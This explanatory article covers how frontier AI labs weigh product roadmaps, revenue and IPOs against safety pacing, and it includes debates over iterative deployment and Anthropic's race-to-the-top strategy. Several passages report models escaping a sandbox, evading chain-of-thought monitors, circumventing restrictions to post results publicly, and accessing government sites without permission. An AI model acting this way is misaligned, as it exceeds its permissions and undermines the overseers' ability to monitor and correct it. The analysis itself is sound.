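# Commercial product roadmaps and cautious pacing at frontier AI labs

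## How frontier labs decide what to build and when to release it

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are the makers of ChatGPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic) and Gemini (Google DeepMind). They sell access to their models, and like other software firms they keep a product roadmap, a schedule of planned models and features with their release dates and the revenue that depends on them. They also warn that their models could cause severe harm and say they will go only as fast as safety allows.

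Critics doubt that a company can follow a commercial roadmap and still pace itself cautiously. Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that, within two weeks in early summer 2026, both companies published warnings that AI was advancing faster than regulation, launched their most powerful models to date and filed confidentially to go public. The timing is awkward for the labs, but it proves little about whether commercial schedules drove any safety decision. Judging that requires some knowledge of how a model is made and who can delay it.

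### The money

At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's own expectations, according to reporting summarized by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. This was blamed partly on the poor reception of its newest model, GPT-6.2. Annualized revenue is an informal measure, calculated by scaling up revenue from a month, a quarter or sometimes a single day to a full year. OpenAI's version reportedly combines income from active subscriptions with a projection of customers' future usage, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. The company expected to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round and planned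 to list its shares in 2027.

Anthropic listed first, and its shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after it sold 980 million of them at $83 each. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* that the sale raised about $81 billion, the most of any initial public offering on record, and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. Four such quarters would total about $67 billion, which is only roughly comparable with OpenAI's figure because the two companies count revenue differently.

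Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could lead some investors to value its stock lower.

### From plan to product

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released to the public on September 3, 2026, is a good example of the process because OpenAI published several accounts of it along the way.

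Labs start by securing computing power, which they book years ahead. Ortutay reports that Anthropic told investors it had already signed leases and other deals committing it to spend $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure, $70 billion of it within twelve months. Executives and directors make these commitments, and they watch the dates of funding rounds and share sales because the sums far exceed current revenue. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as giving its founders the final say, since a special share lets them run the company more or less indefinitely, and they and the employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to guard its mission. Signed leases affect every later stage, because a lab that holds a model back for six months still owes rent for that time.

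Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, comes next. The model learns from a vast amount of data, and senior researchers and executives decide how large the run will be and when it starts. The main commercial constraint is the supply of chips, because chips used to train the next model cannot serve customers who pay for the current one.

In reinforcement learning, the lab sets the model tasks, such as repairing a program, and rewards it for doing them well. Models now practise with real tools and run real code, so they can do damage before the lab has sold anything. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Research leaders run this stage, but safety and security staff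 can interrupt it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that pages these staff when a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, which leaves fewer scarce chips for other work. A promised launch date puts heavy pressure on the lab at this stage, because reinforcement learning is the last big stage before a model becomes a product and a lost week delays everything that follows.

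Testing overlaps with training. Capability tests measure what a model can do, and safety tests measure whether it stays within its instructions and whether its safeguards hold up against misuse. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that some of those flaws had appeared in Astra's training data, so it built a second set from 20 more recent ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra did far better on the new set than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws in the process.

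On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the top level on its scale, and on September 1 it confirmed the rating. A small number of people decide what follows from such a rating. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The executives who decide on safeguards are therefore also responsible for the launch date, the next funding round and the response to a rival's new model.

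Internal deployment is the use of a model by the lab's own staff and systems. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company kept Astra from its staff until the model had passed a set of tests for misalignment, the pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend. OpenAI then restricted the model's use for a period before letting employees use it more widely as a coding agent. No customers are waiting at this stage, but labs still have a commercial reason to move quickly, since a lab whose models speed up its research can build the next model sooner. Anthropic says in its prospectus, as quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. It adds that a misaligned model in this role could introduce vulnerabilities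 into the training of its successors. Mowshowitz considers recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, to be Anthropic's core business plan, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals without it.

A lab can give a model only to selected partners, either before a general launch or instead of one. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos, the first model it publicly deemed too risky for general release. Anthropic was reportedly preparing its share sale at the time, and Fortune (2026) wrote that the unusual stance might pay off in the long run. An upcoming share sale therefore need not push a lab toward release, since investors may value a reputation for care. A lab can also release a model broadly but restrict some of its functions. OpenAI planned to do this with Astra, reserving its most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group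 of testers and giving more defenders access later.

Leadership also decides on public deployment, and rivals' launches influence that decision most directly. Forlini notes that Google's Neon model, which appeared in late November 2026, was already taking market share by December 4. Labs can hide their timing to some extent. On September 1 OpenAI declined to say when the public would get Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and two days later it released the model. Safety measures can make a product worse as well as delay it. According to the same report, Astra's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

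### Three speeds

A lab decides how fast to train stronger models, how soon to use them internally and how soon to release them to the public. These decisions are easy to confuse because a headline about a lab "slowing down" may refer to any of them.

A hypothetical lab finished training model A in January and is working on a stronger model, B. The table shows its original plan and three ways it could change that plan.

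| | Original plan | Later public release | Slower training | Later internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff start using A | February | February | February | June |
| The public gets A | April | October | April | April |
| B finishes training | July | July | November | July |
| Staff start using B | August | August | December | August |

If the lab delays only the public release, its research isn't delayed. From August to October, its staff work with B while the public is still waiting for A. This creates a wide internal-public gap, which is the difference in capability between the models a lab uses itself and those the public can use. If the lab slows training instead, customers get A in April as planned and notice no delay until B is late. The last column is the least natural case, because the lab sells A without using it in its own research, but it is possible.

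In practice, the speeds are less separate than they appear in the table. If A writes much of the code for B, withholding A from staff until June would probably delay B too, and a late release means less revenue to pay for the next training run. But the speeds can still change independently. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning run, meant for future versions of Astra, while smaller training runs continued. It restarted the run on August 28 and released Astra six days later.

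By then, Axios observed, all the frontier companies had settled on the word "pacing" for such measures, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Pacing means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, whereas a pause temporarily halts some or all training, testing or release. Strictly speaking, delaying a release is not enough to count as pacing, because capability inside the lab keeps growing.

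### What safety frameworks and system cards can stop

A safety framework is a lab's published set of rules on which capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic published the first in 2023 and promised in it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. By December 2025, twelve companies had one. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found conditions for halting a release in nine and for halting development in eight.

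OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets out two capability levels. A model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. This is why the finding about Astra affected its development as well as its release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework obliged OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. A framework can therefore delay a valuable model, at least when the lab's own tests find dangerous capabilities and its leaders follow the rules.

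The weakness of a lab's safety framework is that the lab writes the rules, runs most of the tests and judges the results. The lab can also change the framework, and competition can give it reasons to. The version that Anthropic adopted in February 2026, for example, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Outsiders have gained some influence. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so breaking a commitment becomes a legal matter, but developers still largely choose the wording. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document for such laws and said that some of its practices under the Preparedness Framework go beyond what the law requires. Those practices remain voluntary. According to Anthropic, an April 2026 revision of its framework allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request external review of the company's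 risk reports and to approve the reviewers. External review can embarrass a company but does not by itself block a launch.

A system card is the report that a lab publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. Astra's includes sections on resistance to misuse, behaviour in realistic workplaces and the rules for internal use. In it, OpenAI also reports that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra had more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI released it anyway, on the grounds that it was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions and that further safeguards were in place.

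OpenAI published the card on the day of release, so outside readers could not object beforehand. It then revised the card several times. On September 9 it added that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and on September 22 it corrected health-test scores that a misconfiguration had distorted. A card of this kind gives critics, regulators and customers something definite to check, and a lab that knows it must publish one may test more carefully, but the card cannot stop a release.

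### Four positions

People who accept most of this description disagree about what a lab should do. Supporters of iterative deployment, including OpenAI, want labs to release models early and in small steps, because they expect labs to learn things from public use that they can't learn from private testing. Anthropic defends a "race to the top", in which a safety-minded lab competes at the frontier to put pressure on its rivals to copy its good practices. Advocates of closed development want a lab to keep building successive models without releasing them publicly until it judges the result safe. Others want to slow or pause development itself, because they think capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to control them.

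## The case for releasing early and in small steps

OpenAI is the main advocate of iterative deployment and made the case for it in 2023 in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system that can do any cognitive task at least as well as a person. OpenAI wrote that a gradual transition to a world with AGI would be better than a sudden one, and would let people work out what they want "while the stakes are relatively low". In *Ten years*, a post for its tenth anniversary, OpenAI said the policy was controversial at first but was one of its best decisions ever and had become the industry standard.

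### The argument

The fullest statement of this case is OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025. OpenAI says it once expected AGI to arrive in one leap, in which case a lab would learn little from the weaker systems before it and could prepare only by treating them with more caution than their abilities warranted. It now expects a series of systems, each more useful than the last, so that experience with one helps make the next one safe. On this view, deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

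Much of that experience comes from users, because they use the model in ways nobody anticipated and some of them try to abuse it. Testers look for the dangers they have thought of, under conditions that never quite match real use. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the policy on these grounds in November 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems. According to *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), he called the incidents lessons and said that contact with reality was the only known way to make the technology safe.

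Releasing AI in small steps also gives people outside the lab time to adjust. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that society has to contend with each level of AI capability, understand it and integrate it before the next arrives. For example, a school that has already rethought homework because of a mediocre chatbot is better prepared for a good one. Altman added that OpenAI's safety strategy also includes building safe systems and doing technical work on alignment.

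The last part of the argument is that if labs kept their best models to themselves, a few companies would hold power over everyone else. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* describes the safer future as one in which power is "broadly distributed". In an October 2026 interview with POLITICO, which the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) summarised in *Sam Altman专访* (2026), Altman said AI could go wrong through loss of control or through a concentration of power in the name of safety. He said he could not accept one San Francisco lab controlling the technology and handing out its benefits. He presented this as OpenAI's deepest disagreement with Anthropic, though that is a rival's description of Anthropic's position.

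These arguments call for different kinds of release. A few hundred employees or selected partners can find many faults, but society can adapt only to models it can see, and restricted release does little to spread power. Even full public release lets people use a model but not control it, because OpenAI still sets the terms and can switch the model off. Altman partly grants this, writing that the key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes and not by AI labs alone.

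### The quarrel over GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, an ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT, in February 2019. It could write a few coherent paragraphs, but its longer texts often stopped making sense. OpenAI released only a smaller version at first. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, the company feared that people would use such models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale.

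According to *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), many academic researchers thought the danger of OpenAI's model was overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI had given a few news outlets limited access to a demonstration, which did not ease that suspicion. One AI publication wrote an open letter urging a full release. OpenAI released a partial version and, months later, the whole model, and the feared harm did not occur.

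In its 2025 statement, OpenAI said it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" because it then expected AGI to arrive in a leap. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had taken part in the 2019 discussions, publicly objected that none of that caution depended on expecting a leap. He wrote that OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, which was entirely consistent with iterative deployment, and that many security experts had thanked the company for its care.

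Brundage was more worried about what the new account implied for later models. He thought it treated people who raise concerns as alarmists and put the burden of proof on them. Unless they had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, the default was to "just keep shipping". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

Brundage has the better case on the history, because a fear that people will mass-produce abusive text doesn't require any theory of how AGI will arrive. Altman moved some way toward Brundage's view in his April 2026 account. He still called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" in retrospect, but he credited it with leading OpenAI to discover iterative deployment.

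The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, pointed out that critics had demanded an immediate open release of the full model when nobody knew what its effects would be. An open release meant publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone could then copy and nobody could recall. The effects turned out to be negligible, but staged release let OpenAI find that out while it could still stop. A delay of some months was worth accepting to avoid a mistake that OpenAI could not have reversed, even if the mistake was unlikely.

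### Small steps and large jumps

The argument depends on small steps between releases, because lessons from one model may not apply to a very different one. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, raised this objection when Nolan asked him about OpenAI's 2025 statement. He said iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little each time. Some of OpenAI's future systems could differ greatly from anything it had released before, and he was not convinced that their impact would change only slightly from one to the next.

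Smooth progress is not enough to prove OpenAI's case. A lab can improve its models steadily but release only every third one, so the public sees a series of jumps. Steady improvement can also produce a sudden change in what a model can do. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the task about 8% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes about 60% of the time. The four extra points would look like a modest gain on a test of single steps, but they turn an agent that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds, whether the task is bookkeeping or breaking into a computer system. Mowshowitz thinks several such changes have already happened, and names GPT-3, GPT-4 and the first reasoning model, o1, among the plausible cases.

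Trager's objection is stronger now than when he made it, because OpenAI's frequent releases in 2026 are not necessarily small steps. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, noted that the company launched GPT-6 Astra and then the GPT-6 Sol and Luna models within a single month, and had planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October. Gangwar also reported that GPT-6.1 was expected to improve greatly on its predecessor, especially at working without human help. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that if AI development continues on its current path, the next few years will probably bring capability jumps as large as those since 2023, or larger.

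OpenAI's best answer is to expand access in small steps, so that even a model very different from its predecessor can reach people gradually. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI conceded that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It said that where risks become too great for ordinary release, it might test a model in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the AI has developed instead of the AI itself.

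OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited use by staff exposed problems that the company's existing tests had missed. The model was trained to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture about distances between points. Earlier models gave up at an obstacle, but this one often looked for a way around its restrictions. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to keep following its instructions over long sessions and added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity and restored limited access for staff.

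This is a good answer to Trager, because the model was a large departure and the company still learned from it at small scale. It is a weaker argument for public release, since all the lessons came from internal use. Mowshowitz would call that closed iterative deployment, and he thinks a lab can responsibly be more aggressive in that setting because it has better options if something goes wrong.

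Small trials miss rare faults. If a fault appears once in 100,000 sessions, a trial of 1,000 sessions has about a 1% chance of showing it, while 10 million public sessions would produce it about a hundred times. Releasing to many users therefore helps developers find rare faults, but those users also bear the consequences.

### Harm that can be undone

Learning from mistakes works only if the mistakes are survivable, and Altman accepts this. According to Huxiu's summary of the POLITICO interview, he said society should tolerate limited and understandable harms in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom, but that a catastrophe must not happen even once. He would restrict frontier models and require testing, but he opposes licensing for models a generation or two behind, even if some bad things happen as a result.

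The condition still holds for most everyday use of the 2026 models. Someone can usually repair the damage from a bad answer or a broken spreadsheet, and OpenAI can change a model that runs on its own servers. The condition holds less well for agents that act on outside systems. The long-running model once entered a public contest for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, but it got past its restrictions and posted them publicly on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six successive record entries later cited it. Nobody was hurt, and the contest gained a useful technique, but the company could not take the information back, just as it could not take back stolen passwords or a dangerous recipe.

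The condition fails for the gravest harms. Pachocki wrote that models were becoming superhuman at breaking in and out of computer systems, and he listed engineered pathogens among the risks of technologies that AI might enable. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI's risks to humanity, told Nolan that gradual rollouts could expose the world to harmful capabilities before a developer had fully dealt with them. But waiting also carries risks. Pachocki sees a short period in which defenders can use the best models to secure critical systems before attackers have anything comparable. That supports giving defenders access first, as OpenAI planned to do with Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions, rather than releasing the same functions to everyone at once.

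### Noticing a fault and acting on it

A lab can learn from the faults in an early release only if it notices them. OpenAI relies heavily on reading its models' written chain of thought, but Pachocki reported that the company's ability to depend on this was "progressively diminishing" for several reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which can teach a model to tidy up what it writes. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing it down. He hopes that monitors with direct access to a network's internal activity will help.

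The monitor for long-running models is some evidence that oversight can recover after a setback. In July 2026 OpenAI wrote that it had observed no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. That is a short period, and OpenAI would have reported the same thing if the monitor had missed a circumvention. The Hugging Face break-in came in the same month. So monitoring in 2026 catches many faults, but it is getting harder as the faults become more serious. It is also poorly suited to detecting slow social harms, which may not show up in any single conversation.

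A lab that notices a fault must be willing to repair or withdraw the model. Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for now, with proper precautions, but argues that it is a good policy only if a lab uses it partly "to figure out when to stop". OpenAI's record on this improved in 2026. On September 28, it held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The week before, the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without permission.

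The decision came a day before Altman was due to address OpenAI's annual developer conference, an awkward time to have no new flagship model, so it is evidence that the company will give up a launch. But OpenAI held this model back before any customer had it. Recalling a model that thousands of businesses have built into their products would hurt the company far more, and public iterative deployment depends most on the willingness to do that.

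In late November OpenAI proposed a more general rule. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before moving past each successive capability threshold. This would reverse the burden of proof that Brundage had complained about, since the developer would have to show that continuing was safe. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, read the proposal's "evolving limits" as amounting to no limits. His scepticism is fair until someone other than the developer sets the thresholds and judges the safeguards.

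### Why critics find the argument convenient

In OpenAI's view, launching a model serves both the business and safety. A launch shows the company how people use and abuse the model, and it brings in revenue that funds the next model and the safety work on it. OpenAI also sees wide sales as a way to give more people access, which it believes protects against concentrated power. In the November post, Altman and Brockman say competition helps prevent this too, and that it drives progress.

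Critics distrust the argument because it so often recommends what a company would want to do anyway. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, told Nolan that the 2025 statement felt like marketing and gave OpenAI an excuse to release things without first testing them properly in isolation. Chaudhry called the approach "reckless experimenting on the public". The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* made a similar point about the April 2026 principles, in which Altman explained OpenAI's enormous purchases of computing power as a route to universal prosperity. A lab that counts only what it learned from a release will also overlook how the release sped up the race between labs. Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had left out the main effects of releasing ChatGPT. The launch set off a surge of interest and spending across the industry, brought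 OpenAI capital and attention, and helped turn it into a product company.

The argument for early release can be right even though it also serves a company's commercial interests, just as seat belts save lives and also help sell cars. But this overlap weakens a check inside the company. Normally, a manager who wants to launch has to answer a colleague who wants to wait for safety reasons. If launching counts as a safety measure, the colleague has to argue against both revenue and safety, and needs stronger evidence to win.

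Altman no longer speaks as if the two interests always align. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported his view that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. In November, according to Ifeng, he said that OpenAI had to balance safety against continued progress and could not please everyone. Katz's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* (2026) reported that at the same event he called the race between labs a bad thing and said that "more caution, not less caution, is warranted". Those remarks fit the models of 2026 better than the 2025 claim that deployment aids safety. That claim was most plausible when the worst a released model could do was write something false or offensive.

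## The case for competing at the frontier to raise safety standards

Dario Amodei and the other founders of Anthropic left OpenAI at the end of 2020. They had seen models improve with more data and computing power, and they expected this to continue until AI mattered to the economy and national security. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said the founders did not think OpenAI's leaders took the dangers seriously enough. They started a competitor, which Amodei runs, rather than campaign against the technology or study it at a university.

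### Why a careful lab would want to lead

The case for competing starts from the premise that powerful AI will arrive whether or not any one company builds it. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that holding back either denies people the benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". The premise looks sound for 2026. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February and by October was warning that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, as Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility*.

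If somebody is going to build frontier AI systems, a lab that worries about them can do more at the frontier than outside it, partly because of the research it can do there. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argued that the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how a method changes as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, nobody is likely to produce convincing evidence of it without working on them.

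This is a good argument for having a frontier model but a weaker one for selling it. Anthropic trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and at first used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Sales matter because they fund the next model. Commercial success also makes lawmakers more willing to listen to a company, which *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) concedes even though it calls the strategy deeply flawed.

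### How the race to the top is meant to work

Amodei's "race to the top" means that a lab shows that a responsible practice is possible, and market-like forces then push rivals to adopt it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected another meaning often given to the phrase, which is building safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind.

Amodei's main example is hiring. Anthropic adopts a practice and becomes known for it, and some job candidates choose the company because of it. When one of them accepts an offer, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he writes, the other companies almost always become "much more interested" in the practice. He has sometimes seen the same thing happen through customers and the media. Once rivals catch up, Anthropic needs a new practice to stand out, so in principle the process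 can repeat.

The mechanism is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce and labs compete hard for them. But Amodei names neither a practice that spread this way nor a company that changed its mind, so his account is hard to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the dynamic but worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, giving rivals a false idea of how much it matters to recruits. A rival will also copy a practice to keep recruits only if doing so hurts its business less than losing them would. Publishing a document easily meets that condition, but delaying a flagship model for months probably doesn't.

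Amodei admits to "a real tension" in the strategy. He says the race to the top works better for the leading company, which can do more to raise other companies' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is behind.

The strategy therefore reduces risk only if rivals copy the good practices, the copying does more good than the acceleration does harm, and Anthropic keeps choosing costly practices when its investors would prefer the revenue. These claims can be tested, at least roughly.

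### What rivals copied

The spread of safety frameworks is the best evidence that competing at the frontier can raise safety standards. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has written that it hoped other companies would use it as a prototype. OpenAI adopted a broadly similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. According to GovAI, many of the companies that followed modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

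Amodei told CFR that within a few months "the other companies all followed suit", but most took longer, and governments played a large part. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs that month. California, New York and the European Union later passed laws requiring such documents from large developers. Anthropic supplied the template, and competition may explain OpenAI's quick response, but it took diplomatic pressure and then law to get much of the industry to follow. Supplying the template still counts in Anthropic's favour, since legislators find it easier to require something that companies already do, but this is better evidence that Anthropic can influence law than that the hiring mechanism works.

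A newer practice seems to be spreading in a similar way. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. These are outsiders with ongoing, employee-like access who check whether a lab keeps its safety commitments, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. By November the first had started work, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had called for similar steps across the industry.

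Market competition can also discourage strict safeguards. Anthropic reports that some companies have installed filters like its own against bioweapons requests. Yet according to Constantin, Amodei says that Anthropic's filters are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that rivals sometimes use this strictness to win customers.

A company that others imitate has to be careful about what it relaxes, because rivals can copy a weaker standard as easily as a stronger one. GovAI feared that other companies would use Anthropic's 2026 revision of its policy, which dropped a commitment to pause, as an excuse to loosen their own. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI complained that Anthropic was the first to write a separate, weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on internal deployment. The new laws may explain why Anthropic wrote that framework and why OpenAI also wrote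 a separate compliance document.

Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. GovAI welcomed this as support for a race to the top. But the promise doesn't cover more expensive safeguards, which companies have the least reason to adopt on their own.

### The price of being ahead

In 2023 Anthropic said that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. Amodei told CFR that the company delayed the first Claude by about six months, partly because it was unsure it wanted to "kick off a race". The race began anyway after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

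That reluctance faded. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeats the accusation that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models, and that the company then released Claude 3 Opus and later models that it described as advancing the frontier. Shaya Zarkesh, who worked at Anthropic from October 2024 to the summer of 2026 and led an internal research infrastructure team, describes a similar drift in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026). By Zarkesh's account, the company was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to see pushing toward recursive self-improvement as desirable.

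Zarkesh believes that Anthropic has significantly accelerated the race by pushing the frontier itself and putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to do the same. It also helped Chinese developers, who could train their own models on the outputs of Anthropic's (distillation). This weakens the premise that others would have built powerful AI anyway, because some of them may have got there sooner with Anthropic's help. Zarkesh is fairly sympathetic to the company, crediting it with valuable alignment research and important precedents on transparency, but the claim that it accelerated the race is a judgement rather than a measurement.

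Nobody can observe how the past few years would have gone without Anthropic, but a made-up example shows how its net effect could be harmful. Suppose the industry would run a 10% risk of catastrophe if Anthropic did not exist. Practices copied from Anthropic cut that risk by a fifth, to 8%. But Anthropic's presence also leaves everyone with one less year for safety work, and that year would have cut the risk by a quarter. Losing it raises the risk from 8% to about 10.7%, slightly higher than without Anthropic.

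A great deal therefore depends on how much an extra year would reduce the risk, and Amodei thinks this has changed. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when researchers couldn't learn much about controlling capable agents from the weak models they had, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, Anthropic's early acceleration did limited harm, because it brought forward the models worth studying along with the dangerous ones. Accelerating now would do much more harm, because it would leave researchers less time to study capable models before critically dangerous ones arrive.

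A leading lab could in principle make up for this by stopping near the danger point and using its lead for safety research. CA23 takes this to be Anthropic's real plan but expects the lead to be less than a month by then, which is not long enough to solve much.

### Investors and sacrifices

In October 2026 Amodei answered Calvin with a list of nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. They include its strict biological safeguards, its support for California's safety law when regulation was unpopular, its refusal to sell to companies controlled from China, and its decision to withhold Mythos from general release for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the decisions were expensive, but he thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

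Calvin's own list included a team designing Anthropic's own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on accelerating AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and came before his call to slow down. Zarkesh adds that Anthropic gave way to competitive pressure when it reversed a decision to stop offering zero data retention, under which it does not store customers' data. Together, the two lists suggest that the company will sometimes, but not always, give up revenue for safety. They can't show how often, because outsiders rarely hear about sacrifices a company considered and rejected.

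Anthropic listed its shares so recently that there is little evidence yet of how it behaves under public shareholders. The founders' control limits what those shareholders can do, and the company has some room to disappoint them. According to Mowshowitz, it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, though its commitments for computing power are several times that. Nolan reported that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so shareholders can't later claim they weren't told. Mowshowitz nonetheless reads the document as playing down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety, and as ruling out any unilateral pacing beyond the embedded evaluators. Zarkesh credits the company with since going further by delaying its next frontier pretraining run.

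Anthropic's belief in its mission may put more pressure on it than investors do. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) argues that the company's faith in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively. Zarkesh, who saw this from the inside, was disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that risked falling behind. For people who think Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, keeping it ahead becomes an altruistic goal, and compromises on safety become easier to justify. Those who care most about safety may then want the company to stay ahead, as its shareholders do.

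### Two races at once

Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic pushes its rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward good practices. He thinks this is a bad tradeoff because the practices Anthropic treats as the "top" are woefully inadequate, and because a company can set an example from second place.

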